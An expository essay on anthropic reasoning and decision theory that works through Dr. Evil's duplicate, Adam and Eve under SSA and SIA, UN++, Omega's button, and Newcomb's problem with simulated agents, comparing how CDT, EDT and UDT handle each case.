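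### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

An agent can also be unsure whether he is a copy when someone else has done the copying. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga puts Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force informs him by message that it has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, and that Dup is reading the same message. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the force will treat him well, and if he doesn't, it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the force's messages are always true.

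Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be Dup as to be Dr. Evil. His general principle is that if two people in the same world can't tell their situations apart, each should give equal probability to being either one. He defends it with the example of a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate overnight. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, but they duplicate Al however it lands.

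When Al wakes up, his probability for heads should still be 10%, and it should stay there if he learns that he is Al, since the coin didn't affect which of the two he is. Elga says it should also be 10% if Al learns instead that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails. In support, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al on heads and only the duplicate on tails. Whoever wakes up has learnt nothing new about the coin, because somebody was going to wake up in that state whichever way it landed.

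"Heads and I am Al" is one ninth as likely as either "tails and I am Al" or "tails and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally likely, at 45% each, and the two heads possibilities have a probability of 5% each.

Elga acknowledges that selective waking is the controversial step. Someone who thinks Al should trust his memory of being Al will say that he has good evidence of heads when he wakes. Elga replies that the memory is worthless as evidence of who he is, because he knows that the duplicate would have it too. This is persuasive, but it shows only that the memory doesn't favour his being Al. To get exactly 10%, one also has to assume that nothing else favours his being either man, which is close to what the argument was meant to prove. Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles of this sort usually rest on a confusion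 between risk, where one knows the odds, and uncertainty, where one doesn't, and that they tend to produce incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

If Elga is right about the probabilities, CDT and EDT lead to the same choice. Let D be what Dr. Evil loses by giving up his plans, and let T be what Dup loses by being tortured.

EU(surrender) = −½D

EU(fight on) = −½T

He should surrender if torture would be worse for him than giving up his plans. The duplicate, Dup, already exists whatever he does, so his choice is no evidence about which of the two he is. Unlike the copies with dead buttons, Dup can save himself, so the chance of being a copy affects a CDT agent's choice in this case but not in that one.

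Elga is uncomfortable with one consequence of his view, which is that the Earth's fate could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message by filling his battlestation with brains in vats, each in a state just like his own and each due to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains and should fight on. One brain would be enough against a single duplicate, because surrendering would be as likely to lead to torture as fighting on, and might also end his plans. But the force could make thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil could make millions of brains.

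Elga argues that Dr. Evil's memory of making the brains doesn't prove that he isn't one of them, because someone with that memory can trust it about what Dr. Evil did without trusting that he is Dr. Evil. A reader of pallas's post suggested a kinder plan of the same type, in which we commit to simulating our ancestors and giving them a pleasant afterlife, so that we become more likely to have one ourselves. Another reader thought that this plan failed for the same reason as destroying the evidence about the climate.

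A UDT agent's choice again depends on whose welfare it cares about before the message comes. If Dr. Evil doesn't care at that point what happens to any duplicate, fighting on is worth 0 and surrendering is worth −D, so his policy is to ignore the message, and he needs no brains in vats. If he counts Dup's welfare as his own, fighting on is worth −T and surrendering is worth −D, so he surrenders if T is larger than D, as before. That comparison assumes that Dup exists under either policy. If the force creates duplicates only of people it expects to give in, a policy of ignoring such messages also prevents Dup from being made.

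## Adam and Eve: threatening to create billions of people

In *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, Bostrom (2001) imagines that Adam and Eve are the only people who have ever lived. They know that if they have a child, they will have to leave Eden and will have billions of descendants, and they have a foolproof way to conceive. Adam is tired of hunting every morning, so they resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Bostrom shows that under SSA, Adam can then wait, almost certain that a deer will come.

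Unlike the people at the copying button, Adam knows exactly who he is, and his choice affects only how many people come after him. But if he reasons with SSA and his reference class includes everyone who will ever live, he will find it very surprising to be one of the first two people if billions follow, and not at all surprising if nobody does.

Suppose a wounded deer passes the cave on one morning in 10,000, and that if none comes, two billion people will eventually have lived. Adam's chance of being one of the first two people is then one in a billion, compared with 1 if he has no descendants.

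P(deer | I am one of the first two) = (0.0001 × 1) / (0.0001 × 1 + 0.9999 × 0.000000001) ≈ 0.99999

Adam can repeat this if he threatens to have more descendants. To count on deer ten mornings in a row, he would have to threaten to have more than 10⁴⁰.

An SIA reasoner gives each world extra weight in proportion to the number of people in it, and this cancels the effect exactly.

Deer: 0.0001 × 2 × 1 = 0.0002

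No deer: 0.9999 × 2,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 1.9998

The deer has one ten-thousandth of the total weight, so Adam is back where he started.

The Doomsday argument uses the same calculation. In Bostrom's example, you begin with a 5% credence that there will ever be 200 billion humans in total and a 95% credence that there will be 200 trillion. You are roughly the 60 billionth. Under SSA, being the 60 billionth is a thousand times more likely if the total is 200 billion, so your credence in the smaller total rises to 98%.

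In a third case, an amateur scientist called Joe finds out that no other observer has existed yet. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. If the digit is zero, his cloning machine destroys itself and he will be the only observer who ever exists. Otherwise, the machine makes 10,000 clones of him.

P(zero | I am the first) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/10,001) ≈ 0.9991

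| | Before anthropic reasoning | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's deer | 0.01% | 99.999% | 0.01% |
| Joe's zero | 10% | 99.91% | 10% |
| Only 200 billion humans | 5% | 98% | 5% |

Joe's confidence seems to conflict with David Lewis's Principal Principle, which is roughly that if you know the objective chance of an event, your credence should match it. The principle makes an exception for people with "inadmissible" information, such as a reliable report from the future. Bostrom argues that Joe has inadmissible information because he knows his place in the order of observers, and objective chances leave out facts about who you are. But a report from the future is inadmissible because its content depends on how the event turns out. Joe is the first observer whatever the device does, so only someone who already accepts SSA will think Joe has learnt anything about the digit.

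### An indication without a cause

In *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, Bostrom denies that SSA gives Adam the power to summon deer, though it seems to. Adam's intention indicates that a deer will come but doesn't cause it to, just as a falling barometer indicates rain without causing it.

Bostrom's defence depends on the difference between a conditional probability and a counterfactual. Adam's probability that a deer will come, given that he forms the intention, is close to 1, but it doesn't follow that a deer would have come if he had formed it. To evaluate this counterfactual, Bostrom uses Lewis's theory, in which we consider the possible world most like ours where Adam forms the intention. That world should have the same laws as ours and the same history up to that moment. If no wounded deer was near the cave in our world, none is near it in that one, and under its laws intentions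 can't move deer, so no deer would have come.

Adam can follow this argument, but he lacks the information that makes it convincing to us. We know that many people were born after him, so if he did form the intention, no deer can have come, or he would have had no descendants. If Adam learnt that we were going to exist, he too would be certain that no deer was coming. But he doesn't know this, and he has no reason to adopt the beliefs of people who may never live. An intelligent being outside his reference class who knew the same facts about the world as Adam would also put the chance of a deer at one in 10,000.

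Bostrom accepts that SSA would mislead Adam, but doesn't count this against it. He compares Adam to an unlucky prisoner in a dungeon with 90 blue cells and 10 red ones. If all 100 prisoners bet that their cells are blue, ten of them lose, even though their reasoning was sound. But this comparison makes SSA look more reliable than it is in Adam's case, because nine out of ten prisoners with the same evidence win their bets, while if 10,000 Adams formed the intention, about 9,999 of them would see no deer. Bostrom acknowledges that Adam's case is more complicated, since Adam knows much more about his position than the prisoners do.

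### Whether Adam should believe it

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* objects that this defence misses the point, because Adam's confidence is absurd whether or not he has magical powers. By analogy, suppose a theory required anyone who felt lucky to be 90% sure that a coin would land heads. 90% would be the wrong credence, even though any theory of probability misleads some people.

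The paper also gives a less exotic example, in which a device will destroy the world only if a random number generator picks 47 from the numbers 1 to 50. The chance of that is 2%. If humanity would otherwise go on to have a thousand times as many people as have lived so far, an SSA reasoner with the universal reference class should put it at

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 95%

Present evidence can make us confident of unlikely events in the past. We believe Caesar crossed the Rubicon because his crossing explains things we can observe now. The paper argues that future events can't explain our evidence in this way, so our credence in them shouldn't depend on what their consequences would be. A supporter of SSA will deny this principle, but it is hard to give up when the future event is the output of a random number generator that has yet to run.

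Milan Ćirković has suggested a way to avoid this odd conclusion, which the paper also considers. Perhaps Adam should expect never to get as far as threatening to have a child, just as a time traveller who sets off to kill his grandfather should expect something to stop him. But it would also be odd for Adam to doubt that he will do something easy, merely because of what might follow.

A similar trick seems to work under SIA, but only after a delay. Suppose Adam builds a machine that will make a billion copies of him if a deer comes, each with his memories and each in a dark, sealed room. He then shuts himself in an identical room. Before he goes in, he knows he is the original, and his credence that a deer will come is one in 10,000. Once inside, he can't tell whether he is a copy, and the worlds with a deer contain about a billion times as many people in his position, so his credence rises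 to about 99.999%. Adam can foresee this change, much as Beauty can foresee on Sunday that she will change her mind about the coin on Monday. The result is awkward for SIA, but less so than Lazy Adam, because before he enters the room, the SIA reasoner has no reason to think the machine will get him a deer.

### Which people belong in Adam's reference class

Bostrom calls the advice to Adam and Eve "deeply counterintuitive". In the next chapter of his book, *Observation Selection Theory*, he treats this as a reason, though not a conclusive one, to stop including every observer in the reference class. The philosopher John Leslie, for one, is willing to accept the results.

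Bostrom's revised theory samples from "observer-moments", brief stretches of an observer's life, and lets different moments have different reference classes. In his example, another incubator creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard if the coin lands heads, and only the person with the black beard if it lands tails. Anyone created spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, when they can see their beard in a mirror.

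Suppose a man has just seen that his beard is black. If his reference class includes every moment, moments of knowing that one has a black beard make up a quarter of the class on heads and half of it on tails, so his credence in heads should fall to 1/3. Adam's larger shift in credence works the same way. If the class includes only moments of knowing that one has a black beard, the proportion is 1 on either outcome, and his credence in heads stays at 1/2. Similarly, if Adam's reference class excludes his descendants, the probability that the deer appears stays at one in 10,000.

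He may stay at 1/2 after learning his beard colour, according to Bostrom, but he doesn't have to. In the dark, he would have said that a black beard favoured tails by two to one, so one might expect him to update when he sees it. Bostrom replies that he has also lost a piece of information, since "I don't yet know my beard colour" is no longer true.

But the class can't always be so narrow. Bostrom considers two theories in which the universe is so large that almost any observation is made by some observer. In the first, most observers measure the same physical constants as we do, while in the second only a few deluded ones do. Our measurements ought to favour the first theory, but if our reference class contains only people with exactly our evidence, the measurements favour neither, because such people exist in both universes. Bostrom therefore rejects this minimal class as well as the universal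 one.

This leaves very little room between the two. Suppose a coin determines whether a million people all have red jackets or one has a red jacket and the rest have blue, and you find that yours is red. You should be almost certain that everyone's is red, so your reference class must include people in blue jackets. Now change the first outcome so that only one person exists, in a red jacket. To avoid Adam's shift, your reference class must exclude the people in blue, even though your own experience is the same in both cases. Bostrom's theory allows both choices, but it gives little help to someone who doesn't already know which answer they want.

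### A world government with a plan

Adam's scheme requires a man who knows that he is the first, but Bostrom also describes a version, which he calls UN++, that we might one day carry out ourselves. In the year 2100, an all-powerful, extremely stable world government learns that a series of gamma ray bursts will probably damage human settlements. It resolves that for each burst that occurs, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live.

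Take a single burst with a 90% chance, and a plan to increase the total a thousandfold. Under SSA with the universal reference class,

P(burst | plan, we are this early) = (0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.9%

The plan seems to cut the risk by a factor of a hundred. (It works less well against a long series. If there were 100 possible bursts and each that occurred multiplied the total by 1,000, the probability that none would occur would be only 41%, so the government would have to threaten more colonies.)

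Suppose a burst has a value of −100 and building the colonies adds −50, ignoring for now whether it is good that the colonists get to live. If the government's credence in a burst is q, adopting the plan is worth −150q and declining it is worth −100q. An EDT government uses a different q for each act, while a CDT government uses the same q for both. A UDT government uses the prior, 0.9, because its policy doesn't affect whether stars explode.

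| | Adopt the plan | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| EDT with SSA | −1.3 | −90 |
| EDT with SIA | −135 | −90 |
| CDT with SSA, if it expects to adopt | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| CDT with SSA, if it expects to decline | −135 | −90 |
| CDT with SIA | −135 | −90 |
| UDT | −135 | −90 |

Only the EDT government with SSA adopts the plan. A CDT government that was sure it would adopt the plan would be just as confident that there would be no burst, but it would then conclude that it could drop the plan and still be safe. Bostrom says that "non-causal decision theories" recommend the plan if a burst is bad enough. This is true of EDT but not of UDT, which came later.

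EDT with SSA led the absent-minded driver and the coupon buyer to the best policy, but it fails here because the reference class is larger. The driver's class contained only moments at which he had the same information, so he kept each whole drive at its prior probability. If UN++ used a class that narrow, its credence in a burst would stay at 90% and it would decline the plan. UN++ goes wrong because it compares its own position with that of future people who will know that they live later.

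An SSA reasoner should also doubt that any government will adopt such a plan. Suppose we gave it a 50% chance before considering how early we live. If the government adopts the plan, the chance of our being this early is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.1009 times what it would be otherwise. Our credence in its adoption then falls to 0.1009/1.1009, or about 9%. Bostrom thinks SSA reasoners should find the full scenario about as unlikely as the coincidences it would produce.

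He also warns against using UN++ to settle whether SSA is true. SSA's supporters will say that whatever follows from it is rational, and its critics will say that adopting the plan is foolish, so both would be assuming what they set out to prove. The point about UDT doesn't depend on that dispute. If 1,000 such governments adopted the plan, about 900 would suffer a burst and then have to pay for the colonies.

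### If the coincidence counts as a cause

The CDT government declined because its plan has no influence on distant stars. This reasoning assumes a particular view of causation. Some philosophers hold that causation is just regular patterns, and if the bursts repeatedly failed to arrive after UN++ had threatened to build colonies, these philosophers might have to say that the threats prevented the bursts.

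Bostrom considers what a CDT government should do on such a view. If it adopts the plan, it should believe that the plan prevents the burst, and if it declines, it should believe that the plan would have achieved nothing. While it deliberates, it doesn't know which kind of world it is in and has to guess, using its own likely choice as the best available evidence.

Let g be its credence that the plan would prevent the burst, and suppose that the burst otherwise has its usual 90% chance.

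EU(adopt) = (1 − g) × (−135)

EU(decline) = −90

The government should adopt the plan when g is above 1/3. Since g is high if the government expects to adopt and low if it expects to decline, it should do whatever it already expects to do. Bostrom calls this a "somewhat degenerate decision problem". In *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, Hare and Hedden discuss theories on which what you ought to do sometimes depends on what you believe you will do, a feature they call Decision Dependence.

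A CDT agent has two stable answers in the UN++ problem, but it has none in Bostrom's Meta-Newcomb problem. There, the predictor sometimes fills the opaque box before you choose and sometimes waits to see what you take. A second, reliable predictor tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor will wait, or you will take one box and the first predictor has already acted. A CDT agent that expects to take both boxes believes its choice will determine what is in the opaque box, so it should take one. But if it expects to take one, the contents are already fixed, so it should take both. An EDT agent takes one box and gets the million.

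### Averaging away the harm

The UDT government declined because it cared only about the total cost. Suppose instead that it cares about average welfare, and that the colonists live as well as everyone else apart from the burst and the building costs. Suppose also that the figures of 100 and 50 are losses to each person outside the colonies. If the burst occurs and the colonies are built, one person in a thousand loses 150, which lowers the average by only 0.15.

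EU(adopt) = 0.9 × (−0.15) = −0.135

EU(decline) = 0.9 × (−100) = −90

It adopts the plan, just as the EDT government with SSA does, but without any strange beliefs. It still expects the burst with 90% probability. It merely thinks that the harm will matter less in a more crowded world, which is a reason to doubt that average welfare is what a government should care about. (A government that cares about total welfare may want the colonies as well, if the colonists' lives are good enough. But then it should build them whether or not there is a burst, so the threat adds nothing.)

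Armstrong found the same resemblance in Adam and Eve's case. In an earlier presentation of his theory, *Anthropic Decision Theory VI*, the couple have a 50% chance of conceiving and so of having about 10²⁴ descendants. One coupon pays each of them £1 if they have descendants, and another pays each £1 if they don't. A couple who care about average welfare value the second coupon far more, because £2 shared among 10²⁴ people hardly raises the average. They therefore bet as if they were nearly certain to stay childless. A selfish couple who have always known who they are value the two coupons equally.

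In one variant, everyone is born fully rational but doesn't yet know who they are. A selfish person at that stage is very unlikely to be Adam or Eve if there are 10²⁴ other people, so they would commit to preferring the first coupon if they turned out to be either. Adam keeps this commitment after he learns his name, so he bets at SSA's odds. Armstrong explains that Adam's earlier uncertainty has been "locked in". The UDT agent faced the same choice of standpoint at the copying button. Someone who evaluates policies as though they might turn out to be anyone in the world acts much like someone who averages.

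But Adam would still go hunting if he were a UDT agent that cares about average welfare. Suppose that a deer at the cave is worth 10 each to Adam and Eve, that a morning's hunting reliably leaves each of them 7 better off, and that any descendants would live as well as the couple do now. Under EDT with SSA, staying in bed is worth almost 10. For the UDT agent, it is worth only 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001, because a deer would rarely come, while hunting is worth 7. If the descendants would be miserable, as in the original story, he has even more reason to hunt.

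Both methods give little weight to what happens to a few people in a crowded world, but the SSA reasoner then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. For Adam's plan, this means dividing the deer's weight of 0.001 by a total only slightly larger, which makes a rare deer nearly certain. Rescaling does not affect a choice between two coupons, because neither coupon changes how many people there might be, so the SSA reasoner divides both values by the same number. It does matter when the plan itself determines how many people there might be.

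### Paying for better news

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". He had Newcomb's problem in mind, where EDT's supporters can at least reply that one-boxers get rich. UN++ looks like a better example, but EDT's supporters can attribute the result to SSA and switch to SIA. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer a case where switching doesn't help.

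Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will free John if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns the result, a light flashes twice in his cell. On tails, each flash is red with 90% probability and green with 10%. On heads, the probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later flash is red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between the flashes, so he can't tell whether he has already seen one. He is certain, however, that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

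Consider 100 trials in which the coin lands tails and 100 in which it lands heads.

| | Red flashes on tails | Red flashes on heads | Share that come from tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| John never pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| John pays on red | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

If John pays whenever he sees red, he also sees red in some rounds that would otherwise have been green, so a red flash is slightly weaker evidence of tails. An EDT agent who sees red and cares far more about torture than about a dollar will therefore pay to lower his probability of torture from 90% to 86.7%. CDT and FDT agents refuse because nothing John does can change how the coin landed. A UDT agent also refuses, because the prior chance of torture is 50% whether or not his policy is to pay, and paying costs a dollar.

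In this first version, some ways of reasoning about self-locating evidence would stop an EDT agent from paying. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid this by adding a second coin that makes one flash bright and the other dim. John then never has the same experience twice, and he has the same number of experiences whatever he does. The main views of self-locating belief agree about such cases, and all give the percentages in the table. The tickle defence doesn't stop the agent from paying either, because whether John actually pays is what matters, and he can't screen that off by noticing how inclined he feels to pay.

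Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, would accuse a theory of behaving like an ostrich only if it recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend such pills, but they object that people who pay face torture exactly as often as people who don't. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem win more money, whereas John gets only a less alarming red light. This criticism seems fair, and it also applies to UN++, where governments that adopt the plan suffer as many bursts as those that decline it.

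### A button that seems to show humanity survived

A supporter of updateless reasoning devised a case in which much more depends on the news. Omega put you and some friends into suspension in 2014 and wakes you in 2100. It hands you a box with a red button. If you press it, you and your friends will die painfully. If you don't, you can live fairly normal lives. Omega explains that it would give you the button in only two situations: either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you would not. Otherwise, it would have woken you without a button.

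Suppose you assign a utility of 1,000,000 to humanity's survival and −1,000 to pressing, the prior chance of survival is 50%, and Omega predicts you correctly 99% of the time. If you press, the probability that humanity survived is 99%, and if you don't, it is 1%.

EDT: press = 0.99 × 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 989,000; don't press = 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

The EDT agent presses the button and feels that it has saved the world. A CDT agent doesn't press it, because humanity's fate was settled long ago. A UDT agent doesn't press it either, because it has a 50% chance of receiving the button under either policy.

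UDT: press = 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500; don't press = 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000

SIA doesn't change the EDT agent's choice, since Omega wakes the same people in every case. One reader asked what you would commit to beforehand, which is the test that separates Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion. Committing to press the button would not help humanity. It would only change whether humanity was still alive when you received the button.

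The UDT verdict assumes that you care about humanity in the histories where you never hold the button. The case's author also considered an agent that cares only about histories in which the version of itself that makes the decision exists. Under the same prior probabilities, pressing is worth 494,500 to this agent and not pressing is worth 5,000, so it presses even though it has not updated on anything. The author replied that hardly anyone has such preferences, which would mean not caring about someone who was exactly like you until five seconds ago, when Omega handed the button to you and not to them.

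Another reader asked about an agent in between, which gives the histories without the button a somewhat lower weight, k.

EU(press) = 494,500 + 5,000k

EU(don't press) = 5,000 + 495,000k

Not pressing is better only if k is above about 0.999. An updateless agent that discounts those histories by even half a per cent will press, because it values humanity's survival so much more than its own life.

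## Whether you might be the predictor's simulation

A CDT agent takes both of Newcomb's boxes because its choice comes too late to affect what is in them. This assumes the agent is facing the real boxes. Suppose the predictor runs a detailed simulation of the agent and puts the million in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The simulated agent must see the same room and think the same thoughts as the real one, or the forecast would be poor. So an agent thinking about the boxes can't tell whether it is the real one. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the prediction.

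The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal suggested in the mid-2000s that a causal reasoner who might be the predictor's simulation could take one box. If the idea works in general, a causal reasoner can reach UDT's verdicts without giving up CDT's rule or ignoring what they have learnt.

### Causing the prediction

Assume for now that the simulated agent wants the real one to get the money. If you are the simulation, taking one box rather than two makes the real agent 1,000,000 richer. If you are the real agent, it makes you 1,000 poorer. With equal credence in each, one-boxing is ahead by

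½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500

This figure doesn't depend on what the other version of you does, and one-boxing still has the higher expected value as long as your credence in being the simulation is above 1/1,001. Two versions of you face the choice, so the combined advantage of one-boxing is 999,000. If the predictor never errs, this equals the difference between the two policies' values under the prior.

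The predictor has to ensure that neither the simulation nor the real agent knows which one it is. If the simulation saw a notice saying it was simulated, it could take one box, and the real agent, seeing no notice, could take both and get 1,001,000.

Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006) uses the possibility that you are the predictor's simulation to answer an argument for taking both boxes, which says that a friend who has looked inside the opaque box will always signal you to take both. If you are the simulation, your friend may not be there. A friend who is there and understands the situation will tell you to take only the opaque box, presumably because he can't rule out being simulated along with you.

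Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that only a simulation of someone's thoughts could predict their choice with an accuracy of, say, 99.99%. He assumes functionalism, the view that consciousness depends on how something works and not on what it is made of, so a good enough simulation of a person would be conscious too. He grants that such a simulation may be impossible, because nobody can copy a quantum state without disturbing it and nobody knows how much fine detail in the brain affects a decision. A less accurate predictor could instead categorize people by, for example, where they grew up or what they have read. This method involves no simulation, and Neal thinks you should then take both boxes. He is therefore defending CDT in both kinds of case, and isn't trying to make it agree with UDT everywhere.

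### A predictor that is right three times in four

Cooper and colleagues do want choices to agree with the ex ante optimal policy, even when the predictor is unreliable. In one of their examples, a predictor is right 75% of the time. We can suppose it tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and acts on the result, and on heads it fills the opaque box at random. The agent's position is then like Sleeping Beauty's, because the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails.

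| Where the agent might be | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, real | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails, real | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, simulated | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The CDT agent's advantage from taking one box is

Halfing: ¼ × 1,000,000 − ¾ × 1,000 = 249,250

Thirding: ⅓ × 1,000,000 − ⅔ × 1,000 ≈ 332,667

A CDT agent takes one box whether it is a halfer or a thirder, but only the thirder's figure for the gain, 332,667, fits the prior calculation. In that calculation one-boxing is worth 750,000 and two-boxing 251,000, a difference of 499,000. On average 1.5 versions of the agent face the choice, and 1.5 × 332,667 is 499,000. A halfer can lose money through this mismatch if the predictor is very weak. A CDT thirder takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, which is also UDT's break-even point, but a CDT halfer does so only above about 50.1%.

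Randomising can raise your expected winnings when the predictor runs several simulations. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and follows the majority. If every version of you takes one box with probability 0.99983, your expected winnings are $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if you always took one. At least two of the simulations will almost certainly take one box, and the real you will occasionally take both and get the extra $1,000. A CDT agent that gives itself a 3/4 chance of being a simulation is content with exactly this probability. Neal takes the eight-cent gain as proof that the versions are separate choosers who need not all do the same thing.

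Unfortunately, the CDT agent is also content to always take both boxes. If the other two simulations are going to take both, switching to one box can't change the majority and might lose the agent $1,000. The real agent then leaves with $1,000.

### Dorothea and her twin

Cooper and colleagues describe each case with dependence functions so that their account covers more than Newcomb's problem. A "dependant" is any part of the world whose behaviour varies with the agent's policy, such as a predictor or a twin. Its dependence function gives its behaviour for each policy the agent might have. For the 75% predictor, if the agent takes one box with probability p, the chance of a full box is ¼ + ½p. They ask when a CDT agent can treat such a function as the result of simulations, any of which the agent might be.

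In the main example, the police have caught Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora robbing a bank. Each can cooperate with her twin by keeping quiet, or defect by testifying. The police wake Theodora twice, using a drug to make her forget the first waking, and she protects Dorothea only if she keeps quiet both times. Dorothea's payoffs are as follows.

| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
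|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

The twins reason alike, but Theodora is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

Theodora would behave this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then with probability 5/6 did what the majority of them did, and otherwise did the opposite. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under thirding Dorothea's credence that she is the real one is 1/7.

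Under the prior, her policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². The best policy is to cooperate with probability 0.88, which is worth about 2.19. Under that policy, a real Dorothea loses 2 by cooperating. A simulated Dorothea who cooperates changes the result only if the other two simulations are split and Theodora also cooperates at her other waking, so cooperating is worth about 1/3 on average.

EU(cooperate) − EU(defect) = 6/7 × 1/3 − 1/7 × 2 = 0

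She is indifferent, so CDT gives her no reason to abandon the best policy. If she were certain of being herself, she would defect.

Dorothea's credence of 1/7 in being herself depends on modelling Theodora as running three simulations. If Theodora ran a fourth each time and ignored it, she would behave the same way, but Dorothea's credence would be 1/9. The paper proves that CDT allows the same policies whichever model Dorothea uses. That is reassuring about her choice, but it makes the 1/7 harder to see as a belief about who she is, unless Theodora really does run three simulations.

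### Dependence that simulations can only approximate

A finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function exactly if, and only if, it is a polynomial in the probabilities of the agent's acts that someone could write without negative coefficients. Theodora's function qualifies once we write it using both p and 1 − p:

F(p) = (5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³

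A twin who relied on simulations of you couldn't cooperate with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is your probability of cooperating. That function requires a twin who never cooperates if you never do, and always cooperates if you do so half the time. To get the case of p = 0 right, the twin would have to defect whenever all the simulations defected. But when p is 1/2, the simulations will sometimes all defect by chance, so the twin can't be certain to cooperate.

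In a second version of the story, a drug gives Dorothea a 20% chance of choosing at random, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both occasions with that same probability, so she cooperates at each waking with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). Dorothea's policy is now worth 2.1 + 0.8p, so she does best by always cooperating. No polynomial matches a square root exactly, but Theodora could come close by running many simulations and replacing p in the formula with the share that cooperate. With enough simulations, CDT allows Dorothea only the best policy.

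Cooper and colleagues prove a similar result for every continuous dependence function. For any series of simulation models that get ever closer to the function, some of the policies CDT allows in those models approach the set of best policies. The result is weaker than it sounds, because CDT can also allow other policies when the approximations have many tiny wiggles.

Their last method, "generalised generalised thirding", doesn't need simulations, but the dependence function must be differentiable. The agent starts with the policy π it expects to follow and considers a small step ε towards another policy π′. The dependant's policy then changes as follows, apart from an error that shrinks faster than ε:

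F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ερ(τ(π′) − F(π))

Here τ represents what the dependant would do if the agent "was" that dependant and chose a given act, and the weight ρ measures how strongly the dependant responds. The agent's credence in being a dependant is proportional to ρ multiplied by the expected number of times that dependant acts. In the drug story, the paper's weights are 0.8 for Dorothea and 2 for Theodora, who acts twice, so Dorothea's credence in being herself is 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2), or 1/6. Cooperating leaves her 2 worse off if she is herself. If she is Theodora, it adds 0.2 to the chance that both wakings end in cooperation, which is worth 3 to her.

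EU(cooperate) − EU(defect) = 5/6 × 0.2 × 3 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6

### What the theorems guarantee

If the dependence functions have an exact simulation model, or are differentiable, CDT with these beliefs allows a policy exactly when shifting it slightly towards any act would not, to first order, raise its expected utility under the prior. CDT therefore allows every ex ante optimal policy, but it can also allow worse ones, as it did for the absent-minded driver. In the story without the drug, it allows three policies.

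| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Worth by the prior |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

Cooperating with probability 0.36 is her worst possible policy. So the theorems show only that CDT can permit what UDT recommends, not that a CDT agent will do it.

The theorems also don't specify what counts as a dependant. The paper's prior calculation conditions on the policy, as EDT would, and the dependence can have any source. In the smoking lesion case, with the earlier figures, someone who smokes with probability p has the lesion with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. If the lesion counts as a dependant with a weight of 0.8, the agent should, oddly, have a credence of 4/9 that she is the lesion. She would then abstain, as an EDT agent does. Most causal decision theorists would rather reject the method than accept this result.

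They can refuse to identify with anything that isn't making a decision. Cooper and colleagues suggest a reason of this kind when they say an agent could treat something that will act exactly as it does as if it were a copy. But a 75% predictor doesn't act exactly as the agent does, and neither do most parents. To justify having children this way, the daughter in the Procreation case would need some credence that she was her own father deciding whether to have them.

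### Poisoned wine

The method can fail if a tiny change of policy has a large effect on a dependant. In the paper's example, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that you will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and not drinking 0. Drinking with any positive probability p is worth −100p, so the best policy is never to drink.

Suppose you expect to follow that policy. If you are the real agent, the wine is certainly good, and drinking it would gain you 1. If you are the prediction, your choice makes no difference, since the real agent won't drink even if you cause the predictor to poison the wine. As long as you have some credence in being the real agent, CDT recommends drinking. The paper proves that no theory of self-locating belief can prevent this if it satisfies two modest conditions. First, the theory must assign some credence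 to your being any exact copy of you that might exist, and treat that copy's act as following yours. Second, it must assign no credence to situations that your policy rules out.

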